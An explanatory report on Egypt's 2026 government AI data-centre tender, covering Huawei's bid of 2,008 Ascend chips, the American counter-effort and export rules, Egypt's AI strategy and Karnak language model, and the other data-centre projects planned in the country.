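# Egypt's AI data-centre plans and the choice between Huawei Ascend and American chips (2026)

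## What Huawei offered Egypt in August 2026

Egypt's government has opened a tender for its own AI data centres. On 26 August 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese technology company Huawei had submitted a bid offering 2,008 of its Ascend AI chips and a 12-month schedule for building the centres. Bloomberg also reported that the US State Department was trying to assemble a rival bid from American companies. Egypt does not make chips of this kind, so in practice it must buy them from China or the United States, and each government wants other countries to build on technology from its own companies.

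The order is small by the industry's standards. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* puts it at roughly the training capability of a few hundred top processors from Nvidia, the American market leader. But it could be Huawei's first confirmed foreign sale of Ascend chips, after more than a year of looking for buyers abroad. Bloomberg noted that the tender may also be the first time the US and China have competed directly for a single government's AI project.

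### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the type of program behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. To process a sentence or a picture, the computer turns it into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by a large table of weights, adds up the products, and passes the result to the next table. An ordinary processor has a modest number of cores, each suited to long, varied instructions, while an AI chip has thousands of simple units that do the same multiplication and addition in parallel. Fast memory is placed close to these units so that they rarely wait for data. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's, which grew out of graphics cards, and Huawei's line is called Ascend.

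Training means finding the weights. The developer starts with weights that are close to random, runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right one. The software then works backwards through the tables to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Inference means using the finished model to respond to a request. The chips run the multiplications once for each piece of output, and the weights don't change.

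As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Training takes about six, because the backward step takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Training then takes about 60 billion trillion operations, while an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10 trillion, so the training run takes as many operations as six billion answers. Egypt has more than 100 million people, so that is fewer than 60 answers each. A service that the public used every day would exceed that number within months, and a government that plans only for training can end up with too few machines to run the models it has trained.

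Training and inference also suit different hardware. In training, the chips work on one problem together and must exchange their corrections after every batch of examples, so a slow chip or connection holds up all the rest. Builders therefore prefer many identical, recent chips on one fast network. Inference requests are mostly independent, so an operator can spread them over smaller clusters and can often use older chips, provided that the model fits in their memory.

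### The hardware and the schedule

Huawei proposed 1,408 chips from the Ascend 950 series for a training cloud, a shared pool of machines that users reach over a network. It also proposed two inference clusters with 600 chips in total, and left open whether these would be 950-series chips or the older 910B. The Next Web identifies the 950-series chip as the 950DT, which ranks above the 910C, Huawei's better model in 2025. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) gives only the series.

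Depending on that open choice, Egypt could receive as few as 1,408 of the newer chips or as many as 2,008, and the headline figure of 2,008 "Ascend chips" does not show which. Huawei had already tried to sell the 910B abroad. According to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*, it had offered 910Bs in the low thousands to potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had closed no deal at the time. The Next Web reports that Huawei offered that model because it was making too few of the better 910C. The Egyptian bid differs from the earlier ones mainly because it offers a foreign government Huawei's top model, in the form of 1,408 training chips.

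Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026) wrongly describes the 600 inference chips as a separate system for controlling AI models during their development. The chips would run models after training. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* correctly identifies the two workloads as training and inference.

Huawei proposed a 12-month build, but neither The Next Web nor Channel Insider reports what event would start the 12 months. If Egypt had signed on the day of Bloomberg's report, the centres would have been due around the end of August 2027, and every month without an award delays that date further. Neither article gives the bid's price, the site or the amount of electricity the centres would use. Without those details, nobody outside the tender can work out what Egypt would pay per chip or properly compare the bid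 with an American one.

Business Today Egypt, again citing Bloomberg, lists the intended users as the military, surveillance and other public-sector services. Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest* says the project is formally a tender for computing equipment. Huawei bid jointly with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology and surveillance firm, and their offer also includes software for recognising vehicles and individuals.

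### The American rules that bear on the deal

American export law affects both possible suppliers, through different rules. Companies need the US Commerce Department's permission to send controlled American goods or technology to organisations on its Entity List. The department added Huawei and iFlytek to the list in 2019, in separate decisions. The listing restricts what Huawei can buy. It does not stop Huawei from selling, and it does not by itself make an Egyptian ministry's purchase unlawful. But it is one reason a foreign buyer has to ask whether Huawei can deliver. Another is that American limits on the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment have kept Huawei's output of AI chips down.

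Buyers of Ascend chips face their own legal risk, though its extent is unclear. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned in guidance that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US export controls. It then removed the global wording during a dispute with Beijing, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Using certain Huawei accelerators without US approval can still carry a penalty, according to The Next Web's summary of the American position in August 2026. It is not known whether American officials have raised this with Cairo.

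Malaysia has already backed away from a similar plan under American pressure. In 2025 it announced a national AI system on Huawei chips, on about the same scale as the Egyptian proposal. The White House raised concerns, and the office of Teo Nie Ching, the deputy minister who had spoken about the project, told Bloomberg without explanation that it was retracting her remarks on Huawei. An Egyptian announcement that Huawei had won would therefore be weaker evidence of a sale than delivery of the chips.

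An export licence is the US government's permission to ship controlled goods to a given buyer. AI chips bound for Egypt have needed one since 2023, and about 40 countries are in the same position. The supplier applies, and the government can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. Nvidia or its American rival AMD could therefore win the Egyptian tender but be unable to deliver until Washington agreed. Channel Insider notes that this gives the US government a potential say over which American-designed processors Egypt receives and on what terms. Ascend chips do not go through this procedure, which is part of their appeal to a buyer who does not want to wait for US approval. Under the 2025 guidance, however, such a buyer cannot ignore American law altogether.

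### How much of the report rests on documents

Nearly everything public about the bid comes from one Bloomberg report by Mackenzie Hawkins, with contributions from Gao Yuan and Matt Day. Hawkins drew on documents she had reviewed and on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Next Web, Channel Insider, Business Today Egypt and MEA Tech Watch all work from that report, so their agreement on the figure of 2,008 chips does not independently confirm it.

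The documents are the stronger part of the evidence. They include a 102-page presentation, and they are the source for the descriptions of the recognition software, a city-wide monitoring screen and a slide whose video examples carry the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security. The source of the chip counts and the 12-month schedule is less clear. The Next Web presents them as terms of the tender offer, which suggests a written source, while Business Today Egypt credits the chip counts to "sources and documents". A written bid would have to contain such figures, and a number as specific as 1,408 is unlikely to have been invented or to come from a garbled verbal account.

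The reporting on the American response probably relies only on people's accounts, since a Huawei sales presentation is unlikely to record the State Department's later calls. The department's on-the-record statement only partly supports those accounts. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the US was discussing AI with dozens of countries, including Egypt, but did not announce an offer. Some later articles nevertheless treat the outreach as a finished bid. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* calls Egypt the first country with bids from both superpowers, though it also describes the American counter-offer as outreach to three companies. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, writes that Washington responded with a rival offer. Channel Insider's statement that no competing US bid had been confirmed fits the known facts better.

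Huawei and Microsoft declined to comment. Nvidia, AMD and iFlytek did not respond, and Egypt's foreign ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The presentation's length is good evidence that Huawei made a serious offer, but it does not show how Egyptian officials received it.

### A bid, not a trial

The articles describe a proposal that Egypt had not accepted, rather than a trial of Ascend chips already under way. The word "test" in the web address of Bloomberg's article refers to a test of American technology diplomacy. The Next Web and Channel Insider both write that a completed sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips to any country, which would be untrue if there were already a publicly acknowledged trial in Egypt.

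Huawei's other projects in Egypt add to the confusion. In April 2026 the company held an AI data-centre summit there, where it presented its plans for North Africa and published a reference design, or model plan, for AI data centres. Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026) reported the event from a press release. A data and cloud-computing centre for the Egyptian government opened in June. Huawei built it with PowerChina, a Chinese state-owned construction group. Shfa News' *بطاقة تعاون صيني مصري جديدة* (2026), an Arabic article carrying a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, calls it Egypt's first government data centre for AI.

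Huawei has already built a government data centre in Egypt whose publicity mentions AI, and it also sells commercial cloud services from Cairo. That doesn't mean Ascend chips are in use there, because a government cloud can run on ordinary servers and a builder can install other companies' processors. Some Ascend chips may be in use in Cairo without any announcement, but nobody had publicly confirmed this by late August, when reporters were still describing the Egyptian bid as a possible first.

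### Events from August to December 2026

- **26 August:** Bloomberg reports the Huawei bid and the State Department's approach to Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. On the same day, according to theCUBE Research, Beijing announces that China's president, Xi Jinping, will visit Cairo.
- **27 August:** Channel Insider reports that Egypt has not announced a winning bidder.
- **1 September:** Xi arrives in Cairo for a three-day state visit, which Fortune (2026) describes as his first trip to Egypt in a decade. He and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agree to expand cooperation on AI, as Lee reports.
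- **Early September, after Xi's departure:** Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, meets a US consortium of data-centre developers, according to Egyptian state media cited by Lee.
- **8 September:** Thompson (2026) writes that Egypt has yet to announce a decision on the tender.
- **9 September:** Cyprus News Agency's *Η Αίγυπτος θα κατασκευάσει κέντρο δεδομένων ΤΝ αξίας $1 δις* (2026) carries an AFP report that Egypt plans a $1 billion data centre with Nvidia technology, a project separate from the tender.
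- **23 October:** Whitehead (2026), in *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*, reports a plan for five to seven large data centres over the next four to five years.
- **5 December:** No public report of an award has surfaced, and Thompson's remark of 8 September remains the latest dated statement on the tender's status.

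## The data centres Egypt is planning

The government tender is one of several plans for new data centres in Egypt. Private companies have announced larger projects, and the communications ministry wants five to seven very large sites within about five years. Nearly all of these projects are still at the planning stage. The most advanced have a licence or a signed partnership agreement, while others are still being discussed and have no contract.

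### What the computing power is for

The government's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, whose second edition covers 2025 to 2030, is the fullest statement of Egypt's aims. It calls for a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and aims for 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies. Egypt started from a low base. The government lists one high-performance computer with 68 GPUs, the graphics processors used as AI chips, among the results of its first strategy. Huawei's bid offers about 30 times as many chips.

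The best-known target is 7.7% of GDP by 2030, but the strategy is inconsistent about what it measures. The list of goals gives 7.7% as the contribution of the whole information and communications technology (ICT) sector, while a diagram near the end gives it as the contribution of AI alone. Amr Talaat, then the communications minister, also presented it as AI's share, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030*. The strategy's footnote leads to a study by the consultancy PwC of AI's economic impact in the Middle East, so the number probably began as a forecast of AI's effect on the entire economy. Quenum (2026), in *Egypt Bets on Data Centers and AI to Drive Digital Economy Growth*, gives an official estimate of up to $42.7 billion in value from AI, which would be 7.7% of an economy of about $555 billion. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry on the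 strategy (2026) uses the ICT wording in its summary and records that nobody has yet evaluated the strategy. Neither reading of the target shows how many chips or megawatts Egypt needs.

Under the strategy's infrastructure chapter, officials are to survey industries and public bodies, find out how much computing they lack, and write a five-year report on their needs. They are also to plan a national data centre and seek partnerships with hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest clouds, such as Microsoft). To buy hardware, they are to negotiate with at least two manufacturers and sign long-term contracts. A contest between Huawei and American suppliers therefore fits Egypt's written procurement policy, although the policy does not require manufacturers from different countries. The entry for the national data centre does not specify the number of chips, the size in megawatts or the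 budget.

It is unclear whether officials finished the survey of needs before they opened the tender. In June 2026 the government was still preparing a separate national strategy for data centres and cloud computing, on President Sisi's instructions, according to *Egypt Targets AI and Cloud Investment with National Data Centre Strategy* (Moawad, 2026). *Egyptian data center venture targets US$ 1 billion investment* (w.media, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Raafat Hindi, still described the strategy as work in progress in September. One purpose of the strategy is to estimate how much storage and computing the state needs. Either Egypt opened the tender without that estimate, or it relied on an assessment it has not published.

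Karnak, the national language model, is the clearest example of existing demand. The ministry launched it on 11 February 2026. ITIDA's *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), a release from the state agency for the IT industry, ranks it first among Arabic models in two size classes, 30–40 billion and 70–80 billion parameters. Services built on Karnak include a tutor for high-school Arabic and history, and an assistant that explains regulations to citizens and small businesses. In August the ministry began piloting Karnak Chat, a conversational assistant. MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM* reports that the ministry's Applied Innovation Center made the underlying model by retraining open-source models on Egyptian and Arab documents.

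Retraining takes far less computing than starting from random weights, because the model already has most of its language skills. Running the public services will probably take more computing than retraining. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes if each weight needs two bytes. Data-centre GPUs in recent years have commonly had 80 gigabytes of memory, so each running copy would need two of them. If the 68-GPU computer had chips of that size, it could run 34 copies, each serving many users at once, but no chips would be left for research or for training the next version.

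Hindi made a similar argument at the launch of the September project, saying that Egyptian developers had built Karnak and other applications within the limits of locally available computing, and that start-ups and research centres need more, according to the newspaper Al-Dostor (2026). More computing could also be provided without a new state data centre. While Hindi was still deputy minister, the ministry and Microsoft discussed connecting Karnak to Microsoft's cloud infrastructure in Egypt, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt, Microsoft Explore Integration of Arabic LLM Karnak with Azure Cloud*.

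The government also wants data to stay in the country. The strategy makes this a high priority, partly for security and partly because local processing would bring jobs and tax revenue. Officials call the aim digital sovereignty. In his speech, Hindi used the term to mean hosting vital data and applications on infrastructure in Egypt, in line with Egyptian law. Egypt could control where its data are held and which law applies to them, and still depend on a foreign supplier for chips, spare parts and software.

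How much the state will spend is uncertain. Adeli (2026) writes in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* that the government has discussed spending several hundred million dollars a year on data centres and cloud services through 2030. That figure comes from a website called Fares Solution, not a ministry document, and describes spending under discussion rather than a budget. ATNews' *Egypt Targets 7.7% GDP Contribution From AI by 2030* reports a planned state investment of more than $416 million in digital infrastructure, which can include much besides data centres. The strategy aims to create a national AI fund worth $430 million to $860 million, a range based on the 0.1% to 0.15% of GDP that other countries spend when trying to catch up in AI. At $400 million a year, even the larger fund would last little more than two years.

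### Selling computing abroad

The ministry hopes some of the new capacity will serve foreign customers. In June, Hindi named worldwide exports of digital services as an aim, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. In November, *وزارة الاتصالات في سباق 2030* (السيد, 2026) put the ministry's 2030 targets at $9 billion in digital exports and 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) to support data centres. Digital exports usually include outsourcing and software, so data centres would account for only part of the $9 billion.

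Egypt's main advantage is its location. Submarine cables between Europe and Asia land on its Mediterranean and Red Sea coasts and cross the country overland. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so 3,000 kilometres of cable between Egypt and southern France would add about 30 milliseconds to a round trip, which someone waiting for a chatbot's answer would not notice.

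Egypt needs more than the cables to build an export business. Its data-centre operators have to buy capacity on them and compete on price and reliability with operators closer to the customer. Other governments may also require data to stay within their borders, as Egypt wants to do with its own. Egypt could then compete only for work that the law allows to cross borders.

### The projects and their stages

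As of 5 December 2026, there was not enough public evidence to call any of these projects financed or under construction. A project is financed only when investors and lenders have committed the money, and it is under construction once contractors have started work on the site. Data centres are often announced years before they are built. A licence allows a company to build and operate, and a signed agreement divides the work among partners, but the partners may still need lenders, equipment and customers.

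| Project | Owner or partners | Chips | Size and cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tender | Egyptian state | Undecided; Huawei has offered Ascend | 2,008 chips in Huawei's bid; price not public | Bidding; no award reported by 5 December |
| Hassan Allam data centre | Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure and Data Center Solutions, with A15 | Not confirmed | $400 million for the first phase | Licensed in June |
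| Africa Data Centres Egypt | Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies, Elsewedy Electric | Not confirmed | 20 MW at first, 200 MW as target; $200 million, rising to $1 billion | Signed in September |
| "Sovereign AI data centre" | Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies | Nvidia; number not public | Not public | Signed in September |
| Heka Data AI hub | Heka Data and a US consortium | Not confirmed | Not public | Talks in September |
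| Nvidia memorandum | Communications ministry and Nvidia | No order reported | No data centre specified | In preparation in September |
| Five to seven "mega" centres | Not public | Not public | Not public | Announced in October |
| New Administrative Capital project | Aedan Looking Glass, Magnom Properties | Not confirmed | $750 million | Partnership reported in November |

The tender differs from the commercial projects because the state would be the main user. Besides the military and surveillance services, Adeli lists a national population database and the civil registry among the systems the centres would support. Egypt has not disclosed who would operate the centres.

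The National Telecom Regulatory Authority has licensed the $400 million project. Moawad (2026), in *MCIT Backs $400 Million Data Centre Investment to Boost Digital Hub Ambitions*, identifies the licence holder as Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure and Data Center Solutions. Quenum names the company's partner as A15, a technology firm, and lists government agencies, financial institutions and businesses as the intended customers. Quenum dates the licence to Monday 15 May, but that day was a Friday. The correct date is almost certainly Monday 15 June, when the Egyptian Gazette reported the agreement in *$400m data centre project to boost Egypt’s digital ambitions* (2026).

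The company plans to offer ordinary hosting and cloud services as well as AI infrastructure, so AI chips may fill only part of the building. Its data-centre licence was the tenth the regulator had issued in two years. Companies are clearly interested in the Egyptian market, but the number of licences does not show how many holders have built anything.

### The two agreements of September 2026

The September project consists of two agreements, according to ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment*. In the first, Vodafone Business, the pan-African technology company Cassava and the Egyptian industrial group Elsewedy Electric will set up Africa Data Centres Egypt, which is to have 20 MW of capacity in its first three years and eventually 200 MW. The partners expect about $200 million of foreign investment in the first phase and up to $1 billion in total. In the second, Vodafone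 Business and Cassava will develop what they call Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre, which will rent out Nvidia chips as a service. TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals in $1bn AI bet* also separates the two, and calls the $1 billion joint venture "potential". Much of the other coverage treats the project as a single $1 billion data centre full of Nvidia chips.

The AFP report in the newspaper Al Bayan instead describes one 200 MW centre dedicated to AI, costing up to $1 billion. Developing Telecoms' *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* treats the AI facility as part of the larger project, and the two may well share a site. But Cassava's own statement on the AI facility, *Launch of Egypt's First National AI Factory Through Vodafone Business Partnership*, mentions neither the $1 billion nor the 200 MW. Cassava says the facility is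 part of Vodafone Egypt's plan to invest more than 20 billion Egyptian pounds in the current financial year, but doesn't say how much of that will go to the facility.

The cost per megawatt also supports reading these as two agreements. At $1 billion for 200 MW, it comes to $5 million per megawatt, and AI chips and servers alone usually cost several times that. Most of the $1 billion would therefore probably pay for buildings and power equipment, and customers or later investors would have to pay for many of the machines.

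Reports differ on the signing date. Developing Telecoms and most later reports give Tuesday 8 September. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt launches $1bn data centre project, first sovereign AI facility* gives Wednesday, but w.media had already covered the deal on Tuesday. Al-Dostor published Hindi's launch speech on Monday evening, so the ceremony may have taken place that day, with the companies announcing the deal on Tuesday.

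*Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) reports that Vodafone Business will supply cloud services and business customers, Cassava will operate the data centres and manage the relationship with Nvidia, and Elsewedy will handle construction and power. tech.africa's *Egypt’s first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn* notes that the partners have not disclosed how many GPUs they will install, where the site is or when it will open. Without a chip count, nobody can say whether the AI facility would be larger or smaller than the centres in Huawei's bid.

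Cassava's wider plans give only a rough idea of how many GPUs Egypt might get. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US $ 700m AI data centre rollout* describes a plan to install 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years. An equal split would give Egypt 3,000, about one and a half times the number of chips Huawei offered, but Cassava has not announced such a split. The timetable may also slip. According to Williams, Cassava promised Nvidia capacity in South Africa by June 2025 but only began installing it in March 2026.

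Nobody had publicly reported construction milestones or customer contracts in Egypt by 7 November. Even the first phase would be large for the region. Williams cites an industry estimate that Africa has 360 MW of active data-centre capacity, so 20 MW would equal about 6% of it and 200 MW more than half.

### Plans from late September to November

In late September the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on AI, computing and digital skills, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*. Such a memorandum normally records what the parties intend to do and does not oblige anyone to buy or deliver chips. It could make a later order easier, but it does not add a data centre to those Egypt is planning.

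The project that Hindi discussed with the US consortium in early September is at an even earlier stage. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre* names the consortium's partner as Heka Data, whose chairman, Ahmed El-Hefny, led the delegation. The project is a large data centre and AI hub that would use Egypt's submarine cables and fibre network. Officials from the telecom regulator and the state-controlled operator Telecom Egypt attended the meeting, which suggests the ministry took the proposal seriously.

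Several of the five to seven "mega data centres" in the plan Hindi announced in October should be serving foreign markets by 2030 while construction continues on the rest, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt targets up to 7 mega data centres in 5-year technology push*. It is unclear whether the total includes projects that companies had already announced. If it does, Egypt may need only a few more sites to reach five.

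The ministry's 1 gigawatt target from November may refer to the same plan. Split among five to seven centres, it would give each one 143 to 200 MW, close to the final size of Africa Data Centres Egypt. However, 1 gigawatt "to support" data centres could mean either the capacity of the centres or the electricity supply set aside for them. If it means capacity, the target would be nearly three times what all of Africa has now.

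Egypt has aimed for a gigawatt before. While Talaat was minister, the government signed a memorandum with the UAE's investment ministry for data centres starting at 100 MW, with a target of 1,000 MW, according to SAMENA Council's *Egypt, UAE sign MoU to build large data centres*. The UAE ministry is not a named partner in any of the 2026 projects in the table, so the repeated target is better evidence of a long-standing ambition than of progress.

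The most recent addition is a $750 million AI data centre in the New Administrative Capital, the government city Egypt is building east of Cairo. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (2026) reported on 17 November that Aedan Looking Glass, a US technology company, would develop it with Magnom Properties. Although the headline refers to "US firms", the article describes Magnom as Saudi-backed. An American developer would probably choose American chips, but the partnership does not confirm who will supply them.

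### The September deal and the government tender

No public report has shown that Egypt withdrew the tender, and Cassava's statement does not say that the Nvidia project replaces it. Some of the coverage still suggests that Washington won the contest in September, including the title of Lee's article. Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026), based on a Bloomberg report, discusses the Nvidia project alongside Huawei's bid and the US counteroffer, but it does not say that the project replaces the tender either. The companies announced their agreements less than a week after Xi left Cairo, and Hindi attended the ceremony, which could suggest a connection.

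Under the tender, the state would buy data centres for its own use, whereas in September three companies agreed to build capacity and sell it to customers. None of the three is American. Of the suppliers that the State Department approached about a counteroffer, only Nvidia has a known part in their project. Cassava had included Egypt in its plans for Nvidia chips in 2025, well before Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid, so the deal was probably not improvised in response to the bid.

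The September project could still affect the tender indirectly. Cassava lists government bodies among the intended users of its AI facility, so a ministry could rent Nvidia chips through Vodafone instead of waiting for the state to buy its own. This would suit a public service such as Karnak Chat, but would probably suit the military less, since it is unlikely to want its most sensitive work on a commercial operator's machines. If enough civilian bodies rented capacity, Egypt could reduce the order or drop the tender, and Huawei would lose the sale even though no American company had won the bid.

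The US government has not finished its part in the September deal either. The Nvidia chips still need an export licence, and Cassava did not mention one in its statement.

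## The case for Huawei

Egypt's government has not said which bid it prefers, and Huawei declined to comment on its bid. This section therefore draws the case for Huawei from the company's sales presentations in Egypt, general statements by Chinese officials, and outside analysts, some of whom have reservations. Huawei would supply the complete system itself, has put a 12-month schedule in writing, and does not need an American licence to ship. It also has long experience in Egypt, and having a second possible supplier gives the government more bargaining power.

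### A complete system from one supplier

Huawei has offered to build the whole data-centre environment as well as supply the processors, according to MEA Tech Watch. Besides chips, an AI data centre needs enough electricity, cooling, a fast network between the chips, storage, and software that divides the work among the machines. If a ministry buys these parts from different companies and the system runs slowly, each company can blame another's equipment. A single contractor has to find the fault itself.

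The company promoted this approach at its Egyptian summit in April 2026. Its executives presented the SuperPoD, a design that links many AI chips so closely that software can treat them as one large computer. The reference design Huawei published there covers cooling, power supply, building structure and cabling, iAfrica reports. Cui Hong, a director in Huawei's data-centre business, said the company had delivered more than 1,000 data centres worldwide. Many of those are probably ordinary ones. Cui also said Huawei could bring a partly prefabricated centre into use in under ten months, which would leave about two months to spare in the Egyptian bid's schedule.

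Cui also predicted that inference would need more computing power than training by 2026, but the Egyptian bid puts 70% of its chips in the training cloud. Huawei may have followed the tender's requirements, and operators can use training chips for inference too, but Egypt has good reason to ask for an explanation of the split.

The main objection to buying everything from Huawei is that Egypt could find it hard to leave. Mohamed Azzam, a board member of the International Association for Management of Technology, told Alhurra that changing suppliers later could be expensive and might force Egypt to rebuild parts of what it had built. Adeli points out that the company that installs the chips may also provide the maintenance, security, upgrades and next generation of hardware.

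Egypt could copy Karnak's weights to another company's chips. But Ascend programs run on Huawei's CANN software, while Nvidia's chips use CUDA, which has far more developers. Engineers would have to adapt and retest any code written specifically for CANN. A recognition system built on iFlytek's software and connected to the population database would be even harder to replace.

TheCUBE Research advises governments to buy hardware and hosting but keep control of their models, encryption keys and identity systems. The author sells assessments of this kind of risk, but the advice is sensible whichever supplier Egypt chooses. Azzam says Western suppliers can also create dependence. Dependence is probably a bigger problem with Ascend, because Egypt would find fewer outside engineers who know the software.

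### A written schedule and no American licence

Adeli argues that Huawei's offer is attractive because it promises computing capacity inside Egypt quickly. In late August, the American alternative consisted of the State Department's approaches to three companies. According to The Next Web, Washington had launched a programme more than a year earlier to promote AI exports to developing countries, but it had produced no deals. The State Department would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt.

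Anand and Rumley (2026), in *Xi’s Carefully Calibrated Egypt Trip*, expect Egypt to keep accepting Chinese offers unless Washington applies pressure or provides viable alternatives. They say China has generally been more willing than the United States to offer Egypt investment, construction and advanced technology. They write for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank, and are warning US policymakers rather than recommending Huawei.

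The September agreements gave Egypt a possible route to Nvidia chips, which weakens this argument. But the partners have not announced when their AI facility will open, so Huawei still has the only public timetable for a specific number of chips. That timetable is worth more if the contract makes Huawei pay a penalty for finishing late, but neither side has said whether it does.

By buying from Huawei, Egypt can also avoid the wait for a US export licence and any conditions attached to it. This could matter to a government that wants computing for its military and surveillance services. Azzam describes Huawei's processors as cheaper than Nvidia's and possibly easier to obtain, but less powerful and with less established software. He thinks American restrictions could lead developing countries to buy whatever is available, even if it performs less well.

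Chinese officials emphasise access when they describe their offer. In June, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said AI should not be reserved for major powers or become an arena for confrontation, Xinhua reported. In July, Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told his Egyptian counterpart that China was ready to deepen cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM says China ready to deepen trade, AI cooperation with Egypt* (2026). Neither statement commits China to supplying Egypt with chips.

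China also promotes open models, which users can download and adapt without paying an American developer. CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026) argues that many countries may find this more attractive than Washington's offer. But Egypt does not need Ascend chips to use Chinese models. The Next Web notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI developers, still run on Nvidia hardware.

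US policy could still affect the project even if it avoids the licence. Azzam warns that tighter restrictions could interrupt deliveries of chips or software updates even after the centres open. American warnings about using Ascend chips add a legal risk for Egypt itself.

### Huawei's record in Egypt

Huawei has worked in Egypt for about 25 years, according to theCUBE Research. Its largest public commitments there are in cloud computing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt to Host Huawei's First MENA Cloud Platform* reports that Huawei and Telecom Egypt signed a memorandum in 2019 for what the telecom ministry called Huawei's first cloud platform in the Middle East and North Africa. In 2024 Huawei opened a cloud region in Cairo, a local set of data-centre services that customers can rent. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Brings AI to Egypt* describes it as the country's first public cloud, intended to serve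 Egypt and 28 African countries.

| Commitment | What had happened by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud platform with Telecom Egypt (2019) | Cairo cloud region opened in 2024 |
| $300 million of investment over five years (2024) | No public figure for the amount spent |
| Training for more than 100,000 young Egyptians | About 10,000 developers trained |
| Five Chinese-Egyptian technology agreements (September 2024) | No public account of the overall results |
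| Reference design for North African AI data centres | Published in April 2026 |
| Government data and cloud centre, with PowerChina | Opened in June 2026 |

Huawei built the cloud service it had promised, though it took five years. It is unclear whether the service uses Telecom Egypt's data centre, as the memorandum proposed. The government centre that opened in June is more relevant to the tender, because it shows Huawei can complete a data-centre project for the Egyptian state. But it does not show the company can deliver and support a large cluster of Ascend chips there.

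The $300 million pledge is harder to assess. Huawei said $200 million of it would support 200 local software partners. The five-year period is only about half over, so Huawei has not yet missed its target, but without a published account of its spending, Egypt's public cannot tell whether the company is on track.

The training figures may not measure the same thing. TheCUBE Research puts the number of developers trained at 10,000, while China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, describes a goal of more than 100,000 young people. The larger number could include both short courses and professional qualifications. China Daily argues that Huawei is "building capacity" as well as selling products.

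The September 2024 agreements provided for worker training, chip-design research and an open-source Arabic language model. Huawei was to expand its business in Egypt, and a new technology fund had a target of up to $300 million. Alhurra lists this fund separately from Huawei's own $300 million pledge. Egypt has since launched a language model called Karnak, but public accounts of it do not connect it to the agreements.

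Agreements of this kind are common in the region and often reveal little about what follows. Lee reports that Alhurra's China Tracker found dozens involving Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018. The companies had not disclosed the terms of many. The largest contract with a public value was a $206 million joint venture by SenseTime, a facial-recognition company.

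The most detailed independent research on Huawei's work in Egypt comes from Tin Hinane El Kadi, an Oxford researcher who used to work in the company's Algiers office. For *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (El Kadi, 2025), she conducted 107 interviews in Egypt and Algeria with Huawei employees, customers, officials, students and competitors, among others. She found that Huawei adapted its work to each government's priorities, including infrastructure, training and knowledge transfer. This earned it political goodwill in Cairo and helps explain why an Egyptian official might prefer Huawei to a company with little history in the country.

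El Kadi also found that Huawei kept control of its key technologies. Her earlier paper, *How Huawei’s Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns* (2022), describes a research laboratory in Egypt and partnerships with several universities in the region, but concludes that they did not build meaningful local capacity. Her 2024 article, summarised by Shinn (2024) in *Algeria, Egypt, and China's Digital Silk Road*, similarly concludes that Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE gave local firms no meaningful opportunities to improve their own technology. The three works share an author and cover the same two countries, so they do not independently confirm one another.

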